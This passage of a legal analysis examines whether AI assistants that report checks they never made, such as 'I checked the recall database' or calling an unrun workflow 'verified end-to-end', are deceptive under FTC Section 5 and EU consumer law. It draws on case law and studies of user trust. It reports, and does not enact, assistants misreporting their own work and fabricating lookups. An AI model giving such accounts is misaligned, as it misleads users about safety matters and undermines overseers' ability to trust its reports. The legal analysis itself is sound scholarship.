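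The developer's position is more like Rytr's, because its customer is the retailer and the person misled is the retailer's customer. To hold the developer liable under the means-and-instrumentalities doctrine, the FTC would probably rely on what the developer knew. Developers know that their models sometimes report checks they have not made, since they publish test results about it. But the FTC's order refers to knowledge that the customer will violate Section 5, and general knowledge of a model's faults may not be enough. A developer can more easily be liable for what it tells the retailer directly, such as that its model always reports failed searches. The FTC also treats entrepreneurs and small businesses as victims of deception, as it did in the Air AI case that DiResta describes.

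Brinsa distinguishes between the developer's decisions, the deployer's decisions and the user's request, and points out that they can combine to cause harm. In the retailer's case, an outdated database is the retailer's doing. If the chatbot says it searched the database but never did, the cause may lie in the model's training, in the retailer's instructions, or in ready-made software that connects the two. Sethi and colleagues' test of one such package suggests that a retailer could acquire the problem from a company the parent has never heard of. The retailer could still test the chatbot before launch and compare its answers with the log.

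Hennis explains that the European AI Act also divides responsibility by role, with separate duties for the provider that puts an AI system on the market and the deployer that uses it. For high-risk systems, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable without proof of fault for injury caused by a defect, but only for products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. A family whose child was hurt in a recalled seat might therefore have a claim against the developer for defective software, separate from any claim that the retailer had misled them.

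### The First Amendment defense

A company that accepts an answer as its own may then argue that the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to punish speech, protects that answer. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court described a social media platform's choices about what content to present as protected editorial discretion. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) applies this to language models, arguing that a developer's design choices are a form of editing and citing an earlier ruling that gave video games full protection.

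No court has settled whether a model's output is speech. The main ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after talking to a chatbot character. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that Judge Anne Conway refused in May 2025 to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) criticized the decision. FIRE, a free speech organization, also criticized it in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), stressing how widely people use AI to communicate and find information. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so the case did not resolve the question.

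Even if outputs are speech, the First Amendment does not protect all false speech. Under the Supreme Court's 1980 decision in *Central Hudson*, misleading commercial speech is unprotected, and advertising is the standard example of commercial speech. A developer's advertisement that its assistant consults live sources clearly falls under this rule. An answer about a recall is harder to classify because it doesn't propose a sale. Fraud is also unprotected, but it ordinarily involves a knowingly false statement made to mislead. Section 5 doesn't require intent, which makes a case easier to prove but the fraud exception harder to invoke. A verification claim in an answer could therefore fall outside both exceptions.

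The FTC's better argument is that the claim is a factual description of a service the company provides, and that correcting it requires no judgment about opinions. Techdirt itself notes that the FTC declined in 2004 to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because its chairman thought doing so would require the agency to evaluate news content. By contrast, an official needs only the log to decide whether an assistant searched a database. An order against such false claims would also be easier to defend than a rule compelling companies to publish disclosures. In slides for Kentucky legislators, Coleman (2026) defends AI as a means of expression and recommends using existing fraud and consumer protection law for AI-related harms.

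The defense is also hard to reconcile with the argument about authorship, because a company that disowns a sentence on the grounds that no human chose it cannot easily claim the same sentence as an exercise of its editorial judgment. The company could instead rely on its users' rights. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports the argument that restricting chatbots' output interferes with people's freedom to receive information. That concern is serious when a government wants to suppress a viewpoint, but the parent gains nothing from a false report that a search took place.

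### Section 230 and generated text

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from being treated as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider", so Facebook, for example, is generally not liable for its users' posts. Brown, in *Does Section 230 Protect AI*, reports that Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law as a congressman, thinks it does not protect the companies behind chatbots. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during an oral argument, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*, but such remarks are not binding.

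Court decisions so far depend on what the AI did. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* argues for Section 230 immunity and cites *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which a federal court in California held that a website did not lose its immunity by using generative AI to moderate content. In March 2026, the same court rejected Meta's Section 230 defense in *Bouck v. Meta* because Meta's AI had allegedly helped write advertisements, as Eric Goldman's blog explains in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026). The court later dismissed the case because federal securities law displaced the claims. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply the immunity to generative AI, at least early in a case.

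Collin Walke, a data privacy lawyer, however, told Fortune (2025) that courts would continue to extend the protection as far as possible. He said some had already declined to hold companies responsible for the output of "content neutral" algorithms. Walke thought Senator Josh Hawley had anticipated this by proposing a bill to deny AI companies immunity, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill. The argument for immunity is that a model only rearranges what other people have written. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that this should fail where the false information did not exist in any form before the chatbot produced it.

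On that view, the company is especially unlikely to have immunity for "I checked the recall database." Other people have written similar sentences, but none of them supplied the information that this assistant had looked up this seat. The company would have a better argument if the assistant had copied the false statement "this seat has not been recalled" from a seller's website. Section 230 might then protect the company against a claim over the recall status, but not against a claim over a lookup the assistant had invented.

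## How the law reads implied claims and claims of testing

Once a company is responsible for what its assistant wrote, an enforcer has to establish what the words conveyed. This is easy with "I checked the recall database", which explicitly claims a check. "It has not been recalled" doesn't mention one, so the enforcer would have to show that reasonable readers infer it. The rules for interpreting such claims come mostly from advertising cases about ordinary goods such as cheese slices, juice and shaving cream.

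### Net impression

The FTC judges a statement by its net impression, or overall message. Its 1983 policy statement on deception lists several factors it considers, including the document as a whole, which phrases appear side by side, and the nature of the claim. For instance, the label on Listerine mouthwash put "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" immediately before a line that mentioned colds and sore throats. The FTC concluded that this pairing implied the mouthwash could prevent or cure colds.

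Another of its examples is closer to a verification claim. The maker of Anacin, a painkiller, ran advertisements that generally did not use the word "established", but the FTC found that many of them, taken as a whole, conveyed that there was proof Anacin was superior to its competitors. A company can therefore imply that proof exists without mentioning a test. By the same reasoning, an assistant's answer can imply that the assistant looked something up without using the word "checked".

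For an assistant, the whole presentation would include the earlier conversation, the links beside the answer and anything shown on screen while the user waited. The statement "It has not been recalled" more strongly implies that the assistant checked if it appears under a "Searching the web" progress message.

The FTC considers a practice deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, so a reading can count even if most consumers don't share it. A reading that only a few people would adopt doesn't count, and the FTC's example is the belief that all "Danish pastry" comes from Denmark. If a company targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react, so it would judge a coding tool sold to professional programmers by what programmers understand. The FTC also presumes that a reading is reasonable if the company intended it.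 If a company gives its model a standing instruction to sound thoroughly researched, that instruction could therefore count against the company.

### When the FTC needs a survey

Commissioners can sometimes find an implied claim just by reading the statement. At other times they need *extrinsic evidence*, meaning evidence, from outside the statement, of how consumers understand it. The leading case on when they need it is *Kraft, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1992), decided by the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago.

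In the mid-1980s Kraft advertised its processed cheese slices with the line "Kraft has five ounces per slice", meaning five ounces of milk. Kraft did use that much milk, but about 30% of the calcium was lost in processing. The FTC found that the ads falsely implied that a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk and more calcium than most imitation slices. Kraft argued that the FTC could not find an implied claim without evidence from consumers. It said five commissioners could not know what shoppers infer, especially when they had already learned from the complaint which message to look for.

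The Seventh Circuit ruled that the FTC may rely on its own reasoned analysis when a claim is "reasonably clear from the face of the advertisement". The court described implied claims as a continuum from the obvious to the barely discernible. It took this idea from *Thompson Medical*, the FTC's 1984 decision about Aspercreme, a pain-relief cream that contained no aspirin. Under that decision, the commissioners look at the advertisement first. If they cannot tell with confidence what it conveys, they turn to extrinsic evidence, and the most convincing kind is a survey of people who have read the advertisement.

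Small differences in presentation can determine whether the FTC finds an implied claim. One set of Kraft's ads mentioned imitation slices and showed a glass with very little milk in it, and the FTC found that these ads implied a comparison with imitation slices. A second set promoted the same cheese and its calcium without that wording or picture. The FTC declined to find the comparison in those ads, overruling its own administrative judge.

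The court accepted that Kraft had a strong policy argument and that commentators had made a compelling case for using extrinsic evidence as a rule. In practice, the FTC often has such evidence. Andrews and Maronick (1995) noted that it frequently carries substantial weight in implied-claim cases, particularly where the commissioners' own reading isn't enough.

The Sixth Circuit's *ECM BioFilms, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2017) shows how surveys can help establish what a label implies. ECM sold an additive for plastics, and manufacturers labeled their products "biodegradable" without giving a time. The FTC believed the label implied that the plastic would break down completely within five years, and ECM didn't dispute that this was false. The FTC's administrative judge was not persuaded that the label implied a time limit, partly because he saw flaws in the FTC's survey. The commissioners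 reversed him based on two surveys. For the FTC's survey, a marketing professor collected nearly 29,000 online responses. Adding the label to a plastic bottle raised the share of people who expected it to decompose within five years from 13% to at least 44%. In ECM's own survey of 400 people, 23% gave an answer of five years or less.

The Sixth Circuit upheld the FTC, and noted that it had previously been unwilling to overturn a finding of deception where an ad misled 10% or 15% of buyers. ECM also argued that these consumers were unreasonable because their idea of biodegradation was unscientific. The court answered that the test is the public's impression, which need not be scientifically accurate. A developer could similarly argue that anyone who understands language models knows a fluent sentence is no evidence that the model looked anything up. After *ECM BioFilms*, that argument would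 probably fail if enough ordinary users believe otherwise.

### Claims the FTC usually leaves alone

The FTC generally does not pursue *puffery*, which is praise so exaggerated or vague that ordinary consumers don't take it seriously. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, counts much AI assistant marketing as puffery, including the slogans "Like an expert in your pocket" and "truth-seeking AI companion". No one could prove either slogan false. In his view, an official can verify whether a system "consulted identified sources", and he would limit enforcement over outputs to matters of that kind. Jindia, Benavidez and Wood (2026), in *Comments of Free Press*, oppose any FTC role in judging the ideological content of AI output but, like Sayyed, support action against deceptive claims about verifiable performance.

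A single answer can mix puffery with factual claims. An assistant that says "I searched thoroughly" is making a factual claim that it searched, although thoroughness is a matter of degree. Vague praise can also make a specific claim more believable. The FTC refused to excuse the phrase "electronic miracle" in advertisements for a television antenna because it made consumers more likely to believe the seller's other exaggerations.

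The law is similarly lenient toward opinions if they are honest and consumers understand where they come from and how far they can be trusted. "From my training data, which stops last year, I don't know of a recall" would qualify. "I don't think it has been recalled" gives the parent no way to tell whether the opinion rests on a search or on nothing recent. The FTC is stricter about experts, whose opinions it generally treats as statements of fact because consumers are entitled to rely on them. "Like an expert in your pocket" may be too vague to be a false claim, but it may still make it harder for the company to argue that the assistant's answers are only opinions.

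The FTC also hesitates to bring deception cases about cheap, frequently bought products that consumers can easily judge, because sellers who mislead customers lose repeat business. Sayyed argues that many AI services fit this description, but concedes that some outputs are harder to evaluate than others. A skipped lookup is among the hardest failures to detect. The parent can tell whether an answer is clear and prompt, but would need the activity log to know whether the assistant searched.

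### The proof a seller must hold

A seller can break the law even if nobody shows that its claim is false. Under the *reasonable basis* rule, also known as substantiation, a company needs adequate support for an objective claim before making it. The FTC reasons that most advertisements containing objective claims imply that the seller has grounds for them, so a groundless claim misleads consumers who believe it, even if it turns out to be true.

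The rule goes back to the FTC's *Pfizer* decision of 1972, about a sunburn remedy. The D.C. Circuit's *POM Wonderful LLC v. FTC* (2015), from the federal appeals court in Washington, lists the factors that determine how much support is enough:

- the type of product;
- the type of claim;
- the benefit if the claim is true;
- the ease of developing support for it;
- the consequences if it is false;
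- the amount of support that experts in the field would consider reasonable.

A retailer's chatbot might tell a customer that a car seat on sale "has not been recalled". The model's memory of its training text would be very weak support for that claim, because a mistake could injure a child and checking a recall database takes seconds. The retailer could not justify the claim by searching the database afterward, even if it found no recall, because the FTC requires companies to have a basis for a claim before they make it.

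The rule fits a general-purpose assistant less well. The FTC applies it to objective assertions "about the item or service advertised", and the developer of ChatGPT or Claude does not sell the car seat. If the rule covered every factual sentence an assistant produced, developers would need support in advance for answers on almost any subject. Enforcers would do better to focus on what the assistant conveys about its own work, because that work is the service the developer sells.

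A seller who refers to proof takes on a heavier burden. The D.C. Circuit distinguishes an *efficacy claim*, that a product works, from an *establishment claim*, that science has shown it works. A seller who cites a specific kind of proof must have it. An advertiser that uses phrases such as "tests prove" or "studies show" needs at least the level of support the phrase conveys (Arnold & Porter, 2011). A seller who uses a non-specific phrase such as "medically proven" needs enough evidence to satisfy the relevant scientific community.

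POM, which sold pomegranate juice and supplements, claimed in a 2010 magazine ad that "$34 million in medical research" backed its pills. The FTC concluded that 34 of POM's advertisements and promotional items implied clinical proof that its products treated or prevented serious conditions, and the D.C. Circuit found no basis for setting those findings aside. POM had reported real studies selectively. In one, researchers measured erectile function on two scales. POM publicized the more favorable result, from an unvalidated one-question scale, and omitted the result from a validated 15-question scale, on which the juice made no significant difference. In another, the court noted, blood flow to the heart improved on one of three measures, and POM mentioned only that one.

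Words like "preliminary" and "promising" did not correct the impression, because POM otherwise described the results in glowing terms. But the FTC does not treat every mention of a study as an establishment claim. If a company describes a study in enough detail for consumers to judge it, the company may be claiming only that the study exists.

These distinctions also apply to assistants. "I ran the tests and they pass" claims a specific kind of proof, so the activity log needs to contain a test run in which the tests passed. "Verified" is non-specific, and the comparable requirement would be whatever competent people in the field accept as verification. Claude Fable 5 called a workflow it had never run "verified end-to-end". Like POM, it had some real evidence but claimed more than that evidence supported.

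The courts developed this doctrine for claims about a product's benefits, so applying it to an assistant's report of its own work extends it. An enforcer wouldn't need the doctrine in the simplest cases. If an assistant says "I checked the recall database" but never looked, that is a false statement of fact, and the FTC can call it deceptive without asking how much support the company held. The doctrine is more useful when an assistant did some checking and the dispute is about how much checking its answer implied.

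### A false report of a check behind a correct answer

Suppose the assistant told the parent "I checked" without searching, but the seat isn't under recall. A company might say that the false claim did no harm because the parent received correct information. The closest precedent is the Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Colgate-Palmolive Co.* (1965).

Colgate's television commercials appeared to show its shaving cream, Rapid Shave, softening sandpaper so well that a razor could shave it clean at once. The commercials used plexiglass with sand stuck to it instead of sandpaper. Real sandpaper of the type shown needed about 80 minutes of soaking, and it would have looked like colored paper on the televisions of the day. Colgate no longer disputed that it had misrepresented the speed. The remaining issue was whether the hidden prop would have been deceptive even if the cream worked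 as shown.

The Court found that the commercials made three claims: that Rapid Shave could shave sandpaper, that someone had verified this by experiment, and that viewers were seeing the experiment for themselves. Even assuming the first two were true, the Court held that the false impression that viewers were seeing the proof was a material deception. In the Court's view, Colgate had done the same thing as a seller who invents a celebrity's endorsement or falsely states that someone has certified a product. Such a seller tells the public that it can rely on something besides the seller's word when no such thing exists. The Court also said that sellers may not use misrepresentation to overcome buying habits, even if they think those habits are irrational, and it included "the desire for verification of a product claim" among them.

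"I checked the recall database" does much the same, because it invites the parent to rely on official or manufacturer's records instead of the model's training. The falsehood is also more basic than Colgate's, since the Court assumed that Colgate had run a real experiment off camera, whereas the assistant in variant A looked nothing up.

Justice John Marshall Harlan, joined by Justice Potter Stewart, dissented in part. He argued that the FTC should police whether a claim about the product was true and leave the technique for conveying a true claim to the advertiser. A viewer could buy the cream and some sandpaper and repeat the demonstration at home. A company could borrow this argument when its assistant's answer is correct. But Harlan also assumed that the proof existed, even if viewers saw only an imitation, and an assistant that skipped the search has no such proof. His distinction between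 the product and its presentation also doesn't hold here, since looking things up is a large part of what the parent wanted from the assistant. A rule that excused correct answers would have excused more than half of the unsupported claims that a program caught in *Why Didn't It Check?*.

*Colgate-Palmolive* has limits as a precedent. The Court did not object to props in general, and said that actors could eat mashed potato in place of ice cream as long as the commercial didn't offer the potato as proof of the ice cream's quality. The decision also concerned advertisements meant to sell a product. An enforcer has to establish materiality separately, meaning that a false report of a check would influence a user's choices.

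### Whether "I checked" is only a manner of speaking

A company could reply that nobody takes phrases like "I checked" literally. People write "I see your point" without seeing anything, and a shop assistant says "let me check for you" partly out of politeness. A model trained on human writing learns the same conventions, and users who know they are dealing with software presumably discount "I've looked into this" as they do "I'd be happy to help". On this view, "I checked" is like "Danish pastry", which hardly anyone takes to mean that the pastry was made in Denmark.

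This is right about some phrases. Users learn little from "I've looked carefully at your question" beyond the fact that the assistant received it. "I double-checked the arithmetic" is a borderline case, because a model can rework a sum in its own text without calling a tool. The log of tool calls might then be empty even though the model did recheck the sum.

The argument that readers treat claims of checking as filler is much weaker when a phrase names a particular operation on a particular thing, such as searching a recall database or running a program's tests. Current assistants also write "I checked the recall database" after real searches, so they do use the phrase to report an actual event, whereas bakers use "Danish pastry" as the name of a type of pastry and not to tell customers which pastries came from Denmark. If readers ignored claims of checking as filler, accurate ones would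 be useless to them too. Few companies would want to argue that, given the effort they put into building and advertising search tools.

The legal standards are also unfavorable to the company. The FTC says the wording of an express claim establishes its meaning, so the company would have to explain why plain words don't carry their usual sense. Showing that many users discount the phrase would not be enough if a significant minority still believes it. The company could try to prove with a survey that almost no one does, and the FTC has committed to considering such evidence carefully. Without a survey, the argument that these phrases are only a convention would probably succeed for vague courtesies but fail for claims that name a specific check.

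### The European test

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive similarly bans misleading actions (false information or a deceptive presentation) and misleading omissions. An omission is misleading if the trader leaves out material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, or presents it unclearly. The directive also has a general ban on practices that fall short of *professional diligence* and are likely to materially distort consumers' decisions. Professional diligence is the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect from an honest trader in the field.

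The directive's article on misleading actions lists subjects on which a trader may not mislead, including "the results and material features of tests or checks carried out on the product". Services count as products under the directive. An assistant's false report of a lookup arguably falls under this item, or under the neighboring item on how a trader carries out a service. As in the United States, traders may make exaggerated statements that they don't mean consumers to take literally.

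In 2015 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a single wrong answer to a single customer could be a misleading practice. In that case, which closely resembles an assistant giving a wrong answer, a customer of the Hungarian cable company UPC asked which period a bill covered, received the wrong date, timed a cancellation around it and ended up paying more. It did not matter that UPC had made an honest mistake or that the customer could have found the right date independently. No one had to show a lack of professional diligence, because meeting the test for a misleading action was enough. A company could not easily defend an unsupported verification claim in Europe by calling it an isolated malfunction.

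The European average consumer is "reasonably well informed and reasonably observant and circumspect", and under the directive this is not a statistical test. Judges may look at surveys, but they decide for themselves how such a person would typically react. This could favor a company if a judge believes that a circumspect person knows chatbots make things up, even if 15% of real users don't know it. The directive also lets courts and authorities require a trader to produce evidence for its factual claims, and treat the claims as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or insufficient. For a verification claim, that evidence would be the activity log.

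The professional diligence standard could matter where an answer is neither clearly false nor clearly misleading. A company might fall below that standard if it knows that its assistant sometimes implies it has looked something up when it hasn't, and that an inexpensive change to the prompt would prevent most such claims, but doesn't make the change. An authority would still have to show a likely effect on consumers' decisions.

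### Applying the tests to the car seat

The five answers to the parent's question range from an outright statement about a lookup to an outright denial of one.

| Variant | Under Section 5 | Under the EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| A: "I checked the recall database" | Express claim | False information about the service |
| B: "It has not been recalled" | Implied at most; a survey usually needed | A judge's decision, probably as an omission |
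| C: The same, with an unopened link | Implied on its face if the link serves as a citation | Misleading overall presentation |
| D: "None found", from an empty or outdated result | True report of a search; implies on its face that the search was capable of finding a recall | Misleading presentation or omission |
| E: "I have not looked this up" | No claim of a check | Nothing misleading |

Variant B is the hardest to resolve. A flat statement of fact could come from a lookup, from the model's training or from a guess. The FTC has been cautious about inferring what consumers believe from so little. In a case about craft goods sold in Alaska, it dismissed the complaint because its lawyers had not shown that buyers of unmarked items assumed Alaska Natives had made them by hand. An enforcer who argued that the assistant should have disclosed the missing lookup would also need evidence of what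 users expect.

The survey in *ECM BioFilms* suggests a way to test whether people infer from an assistant's answer that it looked something up. Researchers could show one group the bare answer, a second group the same answer with a statement that the assistant had not searched, and a third group the answer inside a product that its maker advertises as a search tool, then ask each group whether the assistant had looked anything up. If many more people in the third group than in the first inferred a lookup, the advertising would be part of the net impression, and the developer could be liable for a sentence that implies much less in a plain chat window. A retailer whose chatbot tells customers that its own goods are free of recalls needs a reasonable basis for that claim even if customers don't infer a search.

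The meaning of variant C depends on what the link appears to be for. A link placed directly after a sentence, like a footnote, conveys that the page supports the sentence and that the assistant took the information from it. An enforcer could reasonably find that claim from the answer alone, much as the FTC relied on where phrases were placed on the Listerine label. By contrast, "You can confirm this on the manufacturer's recall page" points the parent to a source without implying that the assistant has read it. Many products use layouts between these two, and for those the FTC would be safer with a survey. As in *Kraft*, removing one or two elements of the presentation might remove the claim.

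In variant D, the assistant did search, so the answer is literally accurate. The Seventh Circuit rejected literal truth as a defense in *Kraft* because buyers did not know about the calcium lost in processing. Similarly, the parent doesn't know that the database is a year old or that the search returned nothing because of a mistyped model number. The words "none found" clearly imply that the search could have found something. It is less clear how recent or complete the parent would expect the data to be, and that might take a survey to establish. If the database were current and the model number correct, "none found" would be a fair report and the company would have the proof it claims.

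Variant E contains no claim of having checked, and neither Section 5 nor the directive requires every assistant to look things up. The developer can still be liable for promises it made elsewhere. The FTC lists failure to perform promised services among the practices it has found deceptive. If the developer advertised that its assistant always consults live recall data, "I have not looked this up" would be honest but would also be evidence that the advertisement was false.

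## What users take from a confident answer, and whether it matters to them

An answer that implies a check without stating one violates Section 5 if enough reasonable readers infer the check and the inference is likely to affect what they do. Both conditions depend on how people read assistants' answers. Researchers have studied how much users trust answers and how often they verify them, but have rarely asked what users think the assistant did to produce them.

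### Invented work in real conversations

The programming chats from 2023 and 2024 are a rare record of people receiving invented reports of work. O'Brien and colleagues found 450 chats with a request that assumed an ability the assistant did not have, most often reading a web page or other online material (221 chats). The assistant explicitly refused in only 30.7% of the 450. The share was 62.9% for requests such as drawings, which a text-only assistant can't easily fake, and 25.3% for requests that needed the internet.

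Some users noticed when the model made things up. One had supplied a link to an article, received a summary of a different subject and replied, "what are you talking about?" Another was playing a chess-like game and asked the model to choose moves with a random-number function. After several questions, the model described its numbers as "purely hypothetical examples". In other conversations, users did not comment on fabrications or implausible calculations. One user, who seemed to be doing homework, was told that the Earth's effective temperature was about 0.6 kelvin, when the usual answer is about 255, and moved on to the next problem.

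A user who says nothing about an answer may have believed it, dismissed it or checked it elsewhere, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that such checking need not leave a trace in the conversation. They found that people repeated some mistaken requests more than others. Of the 144 network addresses that sent requests needing the internet, 26 did so in more than one conversation, but none of the 62 that requested images or other non-text output did. Users may learn from a failure they can see but go on believing an answer that falsely implies the model visited a page. It is also possible that people whose requests visibly failed stopped using the service.

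O'Brien and colleagues also cite earlier research in which users of an assistant that could use tools expected its answers to come from looking things up rather than from training data. A parent might draw a similar inference from variant B, "It has not been recalled."

### What confidence and citations add

For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight users, all under 30, about labels that state how confident a chatbot is. One took high confidence to mean that the answer had already been checked: "okay, you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Another said a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". Others took confidence to mean the probability that the answer was right, or how closely it followed its source, and several switched between meanings during the interview. The interviews show that some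 people infer a check from a label or a link, but not how many people do.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were badly wrong, including one that gave a starting dose five times too high. On a five-point accuracy scale, people rated answers marked as high confidence 3.77 on average and those marked as low confidence 3.62. They rated correct answers 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63. Stated confidence therefore affected ratings about as much as correctness did.

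Citations have a similarly small effect on trust. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), 4,927 Americans saw answers from Google's AI search on nine public issues. Adding references raised trust by 0.091 points on a seven-point scale, and invented or broken references raised it as much as valid ones. Trust fell by 0.157 points when highlighting showed how certain the model was. The effect of references varied by subject and was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions. It was not significant for the question about vaccine schedules, the closest of the nine to a question about a child's safety.

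In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a system their own questions. The system gave answers with zero, one or five citations. It found the citations by entering the finished answer into a search engine, so the model had not read the cited pages when it wrote the answer. For some participants, the researchers swapped in random citations from other people's questions. People trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, although relevant citations raised trust more. One citation raised trust as much as five did.

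Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least one, but participants checked citations for only 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.77%). A check meant only holding the mouse over the citation number to see the web address. When participants checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. A link can therefore make an answer more credible mainly because readers don't check it. None of these experiments varied the length of the answer, so they don't show whether a long answer seems better researched than a short one.

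### Where the 90% figure comes from

The FTC made a much larger claim about checking in its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), proposed in July. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) reports that the FTC said consumers accept AI outputs without independent fact-checking more than 90% of the time. Sayyed notes that the FTC's source was a March Forbes article headlined "Anthropic: 91% of Users Do Not Fact-Check AI. Let's Fix That".

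The underlying research is Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026). Anthropic took 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from one week in January 2026, each with several exchanges, and used a language model to label which of 11 behaviors each conversation showed. The behavior "checks facts and claims that matter" appeared in 8.7% of them. The 91% in the headline is the remaining share, in which the model did not find that behavior.

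However, the number is about conversations, not users as the headline said. A user who checked facts in one conversation out of ten would add nine conversations to the unchecked total. Many conversations, such as requests for gift ideas, may also have contained nothing that needed checking.

More importantly, Anthropic could see only what happened inside the conversation, and it acknowledges that users may compare an answer with what they already know or test code and documents elsewhere. If a parent read that a car seat had not been recalled and then checked the manufacturer's website in another tab, that conversation would be counted in the 91% without visible fact-checking. Visible fact-checking was even rarer in conversations that produced code, documents or similar outputs, at 5.5% compared with 9.2% for the rest. Anthropic suggests testing elsewhere as one possible reason.

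In surveys, by contrast, most users say they check AI answers at least sometimes. When Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users in May 2025, 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time, 3.9% said they never did, and 1.4% said they always did. One of the most common methods was searching online for more information, which Anthropic's analysis would have missed. In another survey, *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), only 8.5% reported rarely verifying. But people may exaggerate how careful they are, and those who check some answers may still accept most of them unchecked.

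*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) avoided both problems by recording the web addresses that 199 participants visited. Each participant answered six factual questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Some participants always checked its answers and others never did, depending mostly on their existing attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, rather than on the answer. From Anthropic's data, we can conclude only that users visibly checked facts in about 9% of the sampled conversations.

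### Relying on an answer and believing it was checked

Even an accurate figure for how often users leave answers unchecked would not establish what they believe. Sayyed makes this objection to the FTC's proposal, arguing that the 90% figure may show that consumers rely on AI but not what they expect from the way companies train it. Similarly, relying on an answer does not show that a user thinks the assistant verified it. People may accept an answer because the assistant has been right before, because little depends on it or because checking is tedious.

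People also follow answers that are plainly wrong. *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* describes experiments in which 1,372 participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time. They didn't need to believe that the AI had verified its reasoning to accept it. Conversely, a parent may believe that the assistant searched a recall database and still repeat the search because a child's safety is at stake.

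For a deception case, an enforcer needs evidence that users believed the assistant had checked its answer and that this belief affected what they did. If users rely on an answer without thinking that the assistant looked anything up, the answer has not implied to them that it did. If they believe it did but would have acted the same way regardless, the false belief may not be material. The small effects in the citation experiments don't settle either point, because the researchers measured trust. A reader could be certain that the assistant had opened the linked page and still give the answer the same trust rating as one without a link.

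### Who counts as a reasonable consumer

The FTC judges a statement from the perspective of reasonable consumers, who need not be experts or investigate every claim. Such consumers can know that an assistant makes mistakes without knowing that it may describe a search it never made. Similarly, a person can expect occasional errors from a mechanic and still believe that "I inspected the brakes" means the mechanic looked at them. A company would overlook this difference if it argued that reasonable users know better than to assume a check because 81% of the people in Warren and colleagues' survey had received inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous month.

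The FTC considers how a claim affects the group a company targets, which can make the standard stricter. Its 1983 policy statement gives the example of a cure marketed to terminally ill people, who may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims. By the same reasoning, a company that offers an assistant to seriously ill patients should expect a stricter standard than one that sells a research tool to lawyers.

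General-purpose assistants have no such narrow audience, so the ordinary adult user is the natural starting point. But the assistant writes each answer for one person, who may have just said they are 15 or recently bereaved. It is unsettled whether the FTC would treat that answer as targeted at a vulnerable group. The choice of group could affect the result, because Li and Aral found that references increased trust more among people without a college degree and people who had never worked in technology.

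The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive makes a similar adjustment. A court considers the average member of a group that is particularly vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity if the trader could reasonably foresee that the practice would distort the decisions of that group alone. The court does the same when a trader directs a practice at a particular group, whether or not the group is vulnerable.

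### When a false claim of checking is material

The FTC presumes that a claim is material if it is express, if it significantly involves health or safety, or if it is implied and the company intended to make it. The presumption can also cover claims about a product's central characteristics, such as its cost or how well it works. A company can try to rebut the presumption with evidence that the claim doesn't matter to consumers. For other implied claims, Sayyed points to a note in the policy statement where the FTC promises "special caution" in establishing materiality.

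The table shows how these rules apply to four kinds of question. The last column gives the share of users in Warren and colleagues' survey who thought it important to know when a chatbot was not confident.

| Subject of the question | "I checked" | An implied check | Users who want to know about low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, such as a drug dose | Presumed material | Presumed material | 79% |
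| Safety, such as a car seat recall | Presumed material | Presumed material | Not asked |
| Money, such as a refund deadline | Presumed material | Presumed if it concerns a product's cost; otherwise needs evidence | 72% for financial decisions |
| Trivial, such as a recipe idea | Presumed, but easier to rebut | Needs evidence | 59% for everyday questions |

Materiality also depends on whether the consumer's choice concerns the car seat or the assistant. For the car seat, the false claim matters because a parent might use a recalled seat. For the assistant, the claim matters because it misdescribes the service, and a user who knew the truth might choose a competitor or cancel a subscription. This second argument could apply even to a trivial question, since an assistant that falsely says it looked up a film's release date misdescribes its service just as it would with a recall. An enforcer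 would still do better to begin with safety cases, where the presumption of materiality is strongest and the possible harm is obvious.

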